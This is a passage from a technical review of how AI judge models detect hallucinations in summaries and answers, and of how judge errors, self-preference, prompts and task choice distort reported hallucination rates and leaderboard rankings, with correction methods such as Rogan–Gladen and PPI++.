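Splitting summaries raised HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench by 14 points and AlignScore's by 12.5, but it lowered the averages of the three strongest judges. A plausible reason is that small detectors overlook a single error in a whole summary, while stronger judges usually find it anyway, so splitting mostly adds false alarms. Splitting is therefore worth trying with a small detector but may not improve a strong judge.

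### FaithJudge

FaithJudge gives a prompted judge much more information. When the judge evaluates a new summary, its prompt includes other summaries of the same article, with the words that annotators marked, the relevant parts of the source, and the labels. If an annotator has already marked "1934" in one bridge summary, the judge should easily catch the same mistake in another.

To test the method on FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues had the judge assess each of an article's ten summaries after showing it the other nine with their annotations. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8%, its best zero-shot result, to 84.0%. With GPT-4o, it rose from 65.9% to 79.5%. Most of the improvement came from fewer misses. Adding annotated summaries to the prompt raised sensitivity notably and the false alarm rate only slightly.

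The results differ a lot between the four human labels:

| Human label | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 81% |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 13% |

The 84.0% figure excludes the Questionable and Benign summaries, on which the judge's verdicts were split almost evenly. Tamber and colleagues tried adding "benign" as a third verdict, but FaithJudge chose it for only 10 of the 84 Benign summaries, so they kept the version with two verdicts.

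FaithJudge works only on sources that already have annotated outputs. FaithBench has 75 such articles, and Tamber and colleagues added as many as 150 sources from RAGTruth for each of three tasks. A company that wants to check summaries of its own contracts would first have to pay people to annotate several summaries of each contract. The RAGTruth annotations cover answers by GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period, so they will help less if newer models make different mistakes.

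Labeled examples from other documents may not help a judge as much as examples from the article it is judging. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt with three labeled examples it had previously misjudged, and its F1 on TRIVIA+ went from 69.4% to 69.2%. Their experiment differs from FaithJudge's in several ways, including the number of examples, but the contrast suggests that much of FaithJudge's advantage comes from examples that show where models go wrong on the same article.

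### Improvements since early 2025

Newer general-purpose models are considerably better judges. Si and colleagues compared judges on 12 datasets, including RAGTruth and several sets of news and meeting summaries, and used the corrected labels from *Verifying the Verifiers*. These are some of the F1-macro scores, with the cost of judging about 1,200 examples where they reported it:

| Judge | Average | Lowest of the 12 | Cost |
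|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6% | 45.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 62.3% | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7% | 70.0% | Not reported |
| o3 | 82.1% | 67.8% | $8.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 73.6% | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4% | 76.8% | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% | 72.7% | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4% | 79.0% | $0.10 |

The average rose by ten points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 on the same data. FaithLens, the best small detector, scores nearly six points higher than MiniCheck, the previous best, and roughly matches GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost. The 0.3-point difference between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 means little, particularly because FaithLens's developers ran the comparison.

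These scores can't be compared with the balanced accuracies from Tamber and colleagues, because the measure is different and removing ambiguous examples made the test easier. GPT-4o, which appears in both comparisons, had an average F1-macro of at most 71.9% in the earlier one. The 12 datasets also don't include FaithBench, so they don't show how much better the newest judges are at its difficult cases.

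In the 2026 test by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 came close to human agreement on one set of short answers when the prompt matched the annotators' criterion. Overall, though, the automated methods agreed with a person substantially less than two people agreed with each other. Short answers are also easier to judge than a summary with ten claims and a long source.

### Long documents

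Vectara's change from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3 was partly meant to deal with longer sources. HHEM-2.1-Open derives from T5, a Google model that saw mostly short texts in its initial training, while HHEM-2.3 derives from a newer model that can take in much more text. Vectara compared the two on summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and of meetings (MeetingBank), divided at a source length of 4,608 characters, or roughly 750 words. The balanced accuracies were:

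| | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, shorter sources | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| Interviews, longer sources | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Meetings, shorter sources | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| Meetings, longer sources | 78.6% | 86.0% |

HHEM-2.3 is clearly better than the older model in all four groups. The older model did worse on longer interviews but much better on longer meetings, so length alone doesn't explain its failures. It mainly fails by missing hallucinations. On news summaries from RAGTruth, its sensitivity was at most 37.7% at any source length, while HHEM-2.3's was at least 75.8%.

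Even the better detector missed about 41% of the hallucinated summaries of the shorter meetings. A test that puts everything over 750 words into one group can't show how HHEM-2.3 performs on the leaderboard's longest articles, which have about 24,000 words.

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to test hallucination detection on longer sources. It contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts of up to 94,000 characters, although half the texts are under 2,800. All six detection methods did worse when the text exceeded 5,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, had an F1 of 72.2% on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 62.1% on longer ones. The trained Mistral detector's F1 fell from 70.2% to 50.4%.

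Some of this drop may come from the labels or the mix of examples. People also find long texts hard to check, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time after training, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per answer. F1 changes with the share of hallucinated answers, which may differ by length. The judge they tested is from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models.

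Labeling natural errors in long documents takes long hours of reading, so other researchers have planted known errors instead. For *Fast and Faithful* (2026), researchers had a model answer questions from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, then inserted hallucinations into half the answers. But the HaluEval result suggests that a detector will find planted errors more easily than natural ones.

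### Medical summaries

Many tests of prompted judges come from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. The most common judges were OpenAI models. In the studies that checked the judge against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness with a system that marks suspicious sentences in a medical summary for a doctor to check. GPT-5-mini labels each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the system averages the five scores.

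The system flags every sentence at or below a threshold. Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on sample documents so that at most 15% of documents should contain a hallucinated sentence that the system fails to flag. This makes different judges easy to compare, since a better judge can meet the same target with fewer flags. These are the shares of summary sentences that each judge had to flag:

| Source of the summary | GPT-5-mini | Entailment model | AlignScore |
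|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 13.7% | 48.3% | 66.3% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 61.2% | 58.7% |
| Radiology findings | 24.4% | 40.2% | 34.9% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 22.6% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 49.3% | 20.2% |

A doctor who has to recheck three quarters of a discharge summary gains very little from the detector. GPT-5-mini is much more useful, but most of its flags are still false alarms. In the summaries of hospital stays, about 61 of every 1,000 sentences were hallucinated. GPT-5-mini caught roughly 52 of them but also flagged about 83 supported sentences. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, had to flag every sentence in the two datasets the researchers tried it on.

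These figures depend on labels from GPT-5, which belongs to the same model family as GPT-5-mini and may make the same mistakes. Bedi and colleagues therefore had two clinicians annotate 46 documents. The system flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that the clinicians identified as hallucinated. However, the sample is small, and the researchers had also used most of its documents to set the threshold. Agreement was lower on individual hallucinated sentences than on whole documents, even between the two clinicians.

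Larger studies often check one model against another. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked an automated system's decisions about whether a patient's records supported given facts, and agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" decisions and 86.0% of the "unsupported" ones. The researchers don't treat this as a replacement for review by clinicians. A fact unsupported by the records the model received may still be a reasonable inference or be documented elsewhere.

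A very low hallucination rate doesn't show that a medical judge is accurate. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports on a competition in which Gemma 4 31B, an open model, checked clinical notes claim by claim. The judge flagged 0.08% of the best system's claims as hallucinations. False alarms count toward that 0.08%, so they must have been rare on that system's notes. But a judge that missed nearly every hallucination could have produced the same rate.

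Models and clinicians can disagree often even on simpler questions. For *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), five models and one clinician answered 46 questions about the completeness, not the faithfulness, of each of 50 discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest kappa, 0.50, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.42. Good results on news summaries are therefore not enough reason to trust a judge with medical records. A hospital should test the judge on its own documents, using labels from its own clinicians.

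## How judge errors change reported rates and rankings

A leaderboard's hallucination rate is the share of outputs that its judge flags. This equals the share that people would call hallucinated only if the judge makes no mistakes or has as many misses as false alarms. The gap between the two shares depends on the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

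Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 50 of them contain hallucinations. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of the 50. If its false alarm rate is 4%, it also flags 38 of the other 950 summaries. The reported rate is then 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%, although the true rate is 5%.

In general, if h is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the reported rate r is

r = h × s + (1 − h) × f

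The first term counts the hallucinated outputs that the judge catches, and the second counts the supported outputs that it flags by mistake. FaithJudge has a sensitivity of 81% and a false alarm rate of 13% on FaithBench, so it would report these rates:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 41% | 41% |
| 66% | 58% |
| 100% | 81% |

A judge like this overstates low rates and understates high ones. People found hallucinations in 66% of the FaithBench summaries used for this test, so FaithJudge tends to flag too few, as Tamber and colleagues observed. If it had the same error rates on ordinary articles, where hallucinations are much rarer, it would flag too many.

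When hallucinations are rare, false alarms affect the reported rate more than misses do, because nearly all outputs are supported ones that the judge could wrongly flag. Vectara, using HHEM as the judge, reported a 3.3% hallucination rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reported rate can't be lower than the false alarm rate for any judge that is better than chance, so HHEM wrongly flagged at most about 3.3% of that model's supported summaries. If it flagged exactly that share, the model didn't hallucinate at all. If it raised no false alarms and caught 59% of the hallucinated summaries, as in Vectara's own test on shorter meetings, the true rate was 5.6%. Without HHEM's error rates on these articles, one can't rule out any true rate between 0% and 5.6%.

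### Correcting the reported rate

Solving the formula for h gives a correction:

h = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example with 1,000 summaries, this is (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), which is 5%, the true rate. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to judge models. Both estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labeled.

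The denominator, s − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags supported outputs as often as hallucinated ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unstable as J falls. Because the formula divides by J, a one-percentage-point error in r becomes a two-point error in h if J is 0.5, and a ten-point error if J is 0.1. If J is 0, the true rate can't be estimated from the reported one.

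The correction also fails if s and f were measured on outputs unlike those used to compute the reported rate. Google has published enough about its FACTS Grounding judges to test this.

### The FACTS judges against human labels

Jacovi and colleagues compared the three original judges with human labels on a private set of responses. They give its size as 402 and the ratio of grounded to ungrounded responses as 87:13. The percentages in their table, however, imply 406 responses, of which 62, or 15.3%, were ungrounded. Converted into the terms used here (their "positive" responses are the accurate ones), the results with the prompts they chose for the leaderboard are:

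| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses flagged (of 62) | 27 | 34 | 42 |
| Grounded responses flagged (of 344) | 18 | 39 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 55% | 68% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| Rate the judge would report | 11.1% | 18.0% | 24.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most ungrounded responses, but 59 of its 101 flags were false. The three reported rates average 18.0%, less than three points above the human figure, because Gemini's rate is too low and partly offsets GPT-4o's, which is too high.

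These error rates can be used to correct the scores on the leaderboard itself. Before the check for vague answers, the three judges flagged these shares of the responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, the leader at launch:

| Judge | Flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 6.8% |

All three judges read the same responses, so their corrected rates should agree, but they are still nine points apart. One reason is that the calibration set is small. GPT-4o's false alarm rate comes from 344 responses and has a margin of error of about four points, which alone can move the corrected rate by about seven points either way. The judges may also make different mistakes on this model's responses than on the mix of responses in the calibration set.

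### Old and new judges on the same responses

For version 2, Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on another labeled set, this time of 320 responses. Their figures imply that 68 of these, or 21.3%, were ungrounded. (The ratio they state, 79:19, doesn't add up to 100.)

| Judge | Version of the leaderboard | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
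| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 15% | 1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 29% | 12% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 28% | 21% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 49% | 17% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 68% | 27% | 35.9% |

The new judges are better at finding ungrounded responses. Their F1 scores for that class are 46% and 50%, compared with 25% to 34% for the old judges. Both scores are still low, and 60% of the responses GPT-5 flagged as ungrounded were grounded.

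The average rate on this set would have been 14.1% with the old judges and is 29.7% with the new ones. Changing the judges therefore lowers the average pass rate by almost 16 points on identical responses. This is strong evidence that stricter judges, rather than worse models, caused the nine-point fall in the best FACTS Grounding score between the two versions. The size of the change is less certain because the first leaderboard used two different prompts, and the table labels the older judges' prompt only as "v1".

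The old judges also did much worse here than on the first calibration set. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sensitivity fell from 44% to 15%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was barely better than chance. Correcting the judges' rates on the new set with their error rates from the old one gives −3% for Gemini, −4% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude, while people found 21%. A tester would know that the negative rates are wrong because they are impossible, but would have no obvious reason to doubt Claude's 26%. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors again whenever the models or prompts change.

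### The effect of the judge's prompt

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of the original judges. These are the shares of the 406 responses that each combination would flag, with an asterisk for the prompts they chose:

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template from SimpleQA | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| One verdict on the whole response | 4.2% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
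| Mark each sentence, then give a verdict | 3.2% | 18.0%* | 4.7% |
| Check one stretch of text at a time | 11.8% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| Four labels for sentences | 8.1% | 34.2% | 17.0% |
| Four labels, with an instruction to be strict | 11.1%* | 40.1% | 24.9%* |
| Four labels, strict, with a second check | 27.6% | 52.7% | 45.8% |

GPT-4o's rate ranges from 1.5% to 45.8% on the same responses. The strict version of the four-label prompt raised the rate by 3 to 8 points for all three judges.

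A prompt can produce an overall rate close to the human one and still misjudge many responses, so a close match is not enough reason to choose it. When GPT-4o checked one stretch of text at a time, it reported 14.0%, the closest of its seven results to the human 15.3%. But only 22 of its 57 flags were correct, and it missed 40 of the 62 ungrounded responses. The 35 wrong flags nearly offset the 40 misses. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the same error rates would give a reported rate of 11%.

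### When judge errors change the ranking

If a judge has the same s and f for every model, its errors can't change the order. Subtracting the formula for model B from the formula for model A gives

r(A) − r(B) = (s − f) × (h(A) − h(B))

Any judge with a positive J keeps the better model ahead but shrinks the gap. If J is 0.5, a true difference of four points is reported as two, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

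The order can change when the errors depend on which model the judge is reading. Suppose that model A hallucinates in 10% of its summaries and model B in 12%, and that the judge's false alarm rate is 5% for both. If B's errors are subtler, the judge may catch 80% of A's hallucinated summaries but only 60% of B's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 12% |
| Hallucinations caught | 8.0% | 7.2% |
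| False alarms | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Reported rate | 12.5% | 11.6% |

B now ranks ahead of A, and testing more articles would only make the wrong order look more certain.

Real judges reverse rankings in this way. In the test by Valjakka and colleagues, Mistral-7B had the lowest hallucination rate of the three answering models (12.7%) when Llama-3-8B judged the answers with the factual-correctness prompt, but the highest (51.0%) when people judged them.

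Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of the ten FaithBench models on hallucinations in summaries. They counted inversions, pairs of models that two rankings put in opposite orders. Compared with the human ranking based on all three hallucination labels, Vectara's HHEM leaderboard had 16 inversions and FaithJudge had 6. Ten models form 45 pairs, so HHEM reversed 36% of them and FaithJudge 13%, while a random order would reverse 50% on average.

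This comparison probably makes HHEM look worse than it is. The human ranking covers only FaithBench's 75 deliberately difficult articles, while the leaderboard has many ordinary ones. Some of the ten models were also nearly tied, so their order could change by chance. FaithJudge had the advantage of seeing human annotations for the same articles. Even so, 16 inversions are too many to treat the leaderboard's order as the one careful readers would give. FaithJudge's errors also varied by model, and for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen in particular, it flagged fewer summaries than people had labeled Unwanted.

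Fiedler found a reversal with larger consequences for the correction formula. The experiment compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so the judges were marking answers as correct or incorrect, not looking for hallucinations in a summary. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. These are its estimated leads over Qwen:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
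|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with the same s and f for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Corrected with separate s and f for each model | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

Both judges put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about two to three times larger. The 95% intervals for these wrong estimates excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were around 100 points wide, too wide to be useful.

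Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether it differs between models before applying one correction to all of them. Even when the difference in J is small, a shared correction can distort the comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

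### Self-preference

A judge that favors its own outputs has different error rates for different models. FACTS Grounding also ranks the models it uses as judges, and Jacovi and colleagues found that these judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

The scores that the three judges gave their own and each other's responses provide a rough check on this figure. Each judge scored all three models, so differences in the judges' strictness and in the models' quality cancel out. The judges' scores average 82.9% for their own responses and 80.9% for those of the other two models, a difference of two points.

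Self-preference of this size is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models, but it can change the order of models with close scores. In version 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash's and GPT-5's own judgments make up half of their respective scores. Favoring itself by 3.2 points would raise each model's leaderboard score by 1.6 points. The two models ranked second and third, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro by 0.9 and 0.6 points.

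Tamber and colleagues looked for the same bias in FaithJudge. They had three models judge one another's responses to 511 prompts, which gave these hallucination rates:

| Model judged | o3-mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

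These results show little sign of self-preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini slightly above itself, and o3-mini ranked Gemini above itself. The human annotations in FaithJudge's prompt may reduce self-preference, but three models are too few to be sure. The choice of judge changed the reported rates much more than the rankings, and o3-mini's rate more than tripled between the most lenient judge and the strictest.

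### Length, tone and labels

Judges can also treat models differently because of how the models write. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings with human ratings of whether retrieved documents supported the answers. All three judges examined by length agreed less with people on longer answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as the others on short answers but got much worse on long ones, because it gave the top rating to many that people had marked down. Such a judge will miss more hallucinations from a model that writes long answers. Part of the decline across all three judges occurred because people gave long answers the middle rating more often, and that rating is the hardest to match.

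Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges react to features unrelated to a summary's content. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so the right answer was a tie. With a simple prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie.

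The researchers then added redundant text to one of the summaries or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Each change moved 4 to 11% of the verdicts toward the altered summary. They also labeled each summary with the kind of system that had supposedly written it. When they showed the judges false labels first and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts.

Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalization bias, because the judges' explanations also shifted to fit the labels. The best remedy they tried made the judge quote its evidence first and then score from those quotations alone. With this method, judges changed fewer verdicts after seeing the labels (5 to 22%), and padding or a confident tone had less effect (at most 2%). A prompt that only listed criteria such as accuracy and fluency made the judges more sensitive to padding and tone.

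These results are weak evidence about hallucination leaderboards. The judge models were small, the researchers reported no confidence intervals, and choosing the better of two summaries depends more on taste than checking one summary against its source. A leaderboard can also hide models' names from its judges, but length and tone are harder to hide and vary a lot between models.

### Panels of judges

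Google reduces the effect of self-preference in FACTS Grounding by using three judges. A model that favors itself by 3.2 points gains only about 1.1 points in the average.

A panel can also reduce ordinary errors, but that depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. If three judges each have a sensitivity of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote would catch 78% of the hallucinated outputs and flag only 3% of the supported ones. Averaging the three judges' rates, as Google does, would give the same result as using a single judge. In practice, judges share many mistakes, so a majority vote will reduce errors by less than this.

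The evidence for panels is mixed. On FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues combined o3-mini with three weaker judges by majority vote. The panel's balanced accuracy was 80.2%, while o3-mini alone reached 84.0%. But o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which were closer in quality, did better together than the best of them alone on three of four sets of responses:

| Responses | Best single judge | Majority vote |
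|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of structured data | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| Answers to questions | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| Summaries (RAGTruth) | 84.9% | 88.0% |
| Summaries (FaithBench) | 77.6% | 79.1% |

(The FaithBench figures here are lower because they include the borderline summaries.) Tamber and colleagues still chose o3-mini as the only judge for their leaderboard, to save money.

Li and colleagues tried more elaborate panels with a pool of ten judges. For the task of checking answers against documents, these were the average rank correlations with human ratings:

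| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| Weighted average, with weights fitted to human ratings | 0.65 |
| Judges chosen and weighted separately for each answer | 0.68 |

Adding weak judges to a plain average made it worse than the best judge alone. The method in the last row uses features of an answer, such as its length and topic, to predict which judges are likely to be right about it. It needs human ratings to learn this, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. The best single judge also changed with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at deciding whether summaries were supported but among the weakest at deciding whether they were complete.

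Google went back to one judge for the closed-book part of its benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro alone with a panel that also included o3 and Grok 4, and found the same ranking of models. Using one judge is reasonable for short answers, where it only has to compare a name or number with a reference, but this result doesn't show that one judge would be enough for long responses.

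### Testing judges without human labels

Metamorphic tests change a text in a way that should have a known effect on the judge's score. Adding "The bridge is in New Zealand" to a summary of a passage about the Sydney Harbour Bridge should not raise the summary's faithfulness score. Changing only the formatting should leave the score about the same. Nobody needs to label the original summary, because the test measures only how the score changes.

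*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates writing such tests. An agent running Claude Opus 5 reads the judge's instructions, works out what the judge should be able to do, and invents changes that test those abilities. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then vote on whether each test makes sense. This check is necessary because only 57% of the proposed tests passed.

The researchers ranked 11 judge models by how many of 165 faithfulness tests they passed, and again by how well their scores separated the summaries in FaithBench that humans had labeled faithful from those labeled unfaithful. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. The ranking from an older set of tests, which applies the same fixed changes to every kind of judge, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the FaithBench ranking, because good and bad judges passed those tests almost equally often.

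Such tests look useful for choosing a judge, but no person checked whether they were valid, and the researchers compared rankings on only one human-labeled benchmark, FaithBench. The tests can't be used to correct a hallucination rate. That requires the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate on real outputs, which have to be measured with human labels and can't be replaced by the share of tests the judge passes.

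### Combining human and judge labels

The most reliable remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's outputs and combine their labels with the judge's verdicts on all of them. A method called PPI++ does this as follows:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find hallucinations in 6% of a sample, while the judge flags 18% of that sample and 16% of all the outputs. The sample seems to contain slightly more hallucinations than the outputs as a whole, so the estimate should be lower than 6%. With λ at 0.24, it is 6 − 0.24 × (18 − 16), or about 5.5%. The judge's overflagging doesn't matter, because it affects both of its rates equally.

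The best value of λ depends on how good the judge is, and Fiedler gives it as approximately h(1 − h) × J / (r(1 − r)). For a useless judge, λ is zero and the estimate is the human rate. So unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't become unstable when the judge is poor.

In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ correctly estimated the difference between the two models to be within about one point of zero. In biology, it ranked the right model first but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises testers to make weaker claims when J is low, rather than look for the method that gives the most favorable estimate.

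This approach also allows a more complete margin of error. A reported rate of 5% on 7,700 articles has a sampling margin of about 0.5 points either way, which covers only the choice of articles. If the judge's false alarm rate were one point higher, the reported rate would rise by nearly a point, but the published margin would hardly change. The FACTS intervals have the same limitation. On the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of o1-preview's responses and GPT-4o passed 50.1%, each with a margin of about three points. Neither margin reflects the 19-point difference between the judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an interval that also includes the uncertainty about s and f, and Fiedler computes one by repeatedly resampling both the calibration set and the test set.

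The main drawback is the amount of human labeling required. To estimate a 5% hallucination rate to within one percentage point from human labels alone, people would have to check about 1,800 outputs. Adding a judge with FaithJudge's error rates would reduce that to about 1,500 at best, because most of the judge's flags are false when hallucinations are so rare. Each model also needs a new sample, so covering the more than 130 models that Vectara has tested would take about 200,000 human labels.

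## How the choice of task changes the rate

Even with a perfect judge, a model's hallucination rate would depend on what the model has to read and write. These are the results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, on the FaithJudge leaderboard (Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025)), and on the FACTS benchmarks from Cheng and colleagues:

| Test | Task | Share of outputs that failed |
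|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM leaderboard | Summarize short passages | 6.8% |
| FaithJudge, RAGTruth questions | Answer questions from supplied passages | 9.4% |
| FaithJudge, RAGTruth articles | Summarize news articles | 19.3% |
| FACTS Search | Answer questions with a search engine | 25.2% |
| FaithJudge, FaithBench passages | Summarize passages chosen for difficulty | 36.1% |
| FACTS Parametric | Answer closed-book questions | 42.9% |
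| FACTS Grounding | Write long answers from a document | 63.8% |

Some of this range comes from the scoring. The three projects use different judges, and the FACTS figures include abstentions or vague answers. But the three FaithJudge rows use the same judge, and o3's rate on the hardest of those tasks is still almost four times its rate on the easiest.

### From short passages to long articles

When Vectara replaced its short passages with longer and more technical articles in November 2025, most rates rose, but by very different amounts. These models appear in both editions:

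| Model | Short passages, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal effort) | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | Above 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 44th place to first on Vectara's leaderboard. Some of the climb came from Vectara having dropped many older models by then, but Flash-Lite also passed GPT-5 at high effort and gpt-oss-120b, which had both ranked above it in August.

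When Vectara changed the articles, it also rewrote the prompt and replaced its judge, HHEM-2.1, with HHEM-2.3, which was at least twice as sensitive on news summaries as the open version of HHEM-2.1. If the commercial version of HHEM-2.1 missed as much as the open one, the new judge alone could have doubled a model's reported rate. Doubling would raise GPT-5 at minimal effort from 4.9% to about 10%, but it wouldn't raise gpt-oss-120b from 2.4% to that level. The new prompt forbids inference, so if anything it should have lowered rates. Scoring the old passages with the new prompt and judge would separate the effect of the articles from that of the other two changes, but Vectara's announcement doesn't include such a test.

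Comparisons within the new dataset are easier to interpret because the prompt and the judge stay the same. Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. Rates also generally rose with article length across ten length groups. Models differed in which subjects they handled best, but on average some subjects were consistently harder than others.

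The effect of length is hard to interpret, because a longer article allows a longer summary. Suppose a model makes one claim per ten words, 0.5% of its claims are unsupported, and its summaries use the full 20% of the article's length. A 217-word passage gets about four claims and a 1,000-word article gets 20. The share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.995⁴, or 2.0%, for the passage and 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, for the article, although the share of unsupported claims is the same for both. The judge may also make more mistakes on long articles. And if the technical articles tend to be longer, the effects of complexity and length partly overlap.

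The FaithJudge results show more directly how much the choice of articles matters. The leaderboard uses the same prompt and judge for summaries of RAGTruth's news articles and FaithBench's passages. For the 12 models in Tamber and colleagues' published table, the average rate is 10.0% on RAGTruth and 39.8% on FaithBench. FaithJudge is less accurate on FaithBench, but people also found hallucinations in more than half of the original FaithBench summaries, so most of the difference is probably real.

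### Summaries, answers and business descriptions

RAGTruth's other two tasks are answering questions from supplied passages and describing a local business from structured data. The data consist of lists of attributes and customer reviews from Yelp. All three tasks include an instruction to use only the supplied information and infer nothing beyond it.

For the same 12 models, the average hallucination rate is 6.1% for answers, 10.0% for summaries and 18.7% for business descriptions. The rate for descriptions may be high because turning a list of attributes into readable prose encourages embellishment. For instance, a model might turn one customer's remark into a general fact about a restaurant.

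The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Answers (139) | Summaries (150) | Business descriptions (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 0.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 12.2% | 9.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.0% | 21.3% | 75.3% |
| Phi-4 | 4.3% | 8.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.4% | 14.7% | 12.7% |

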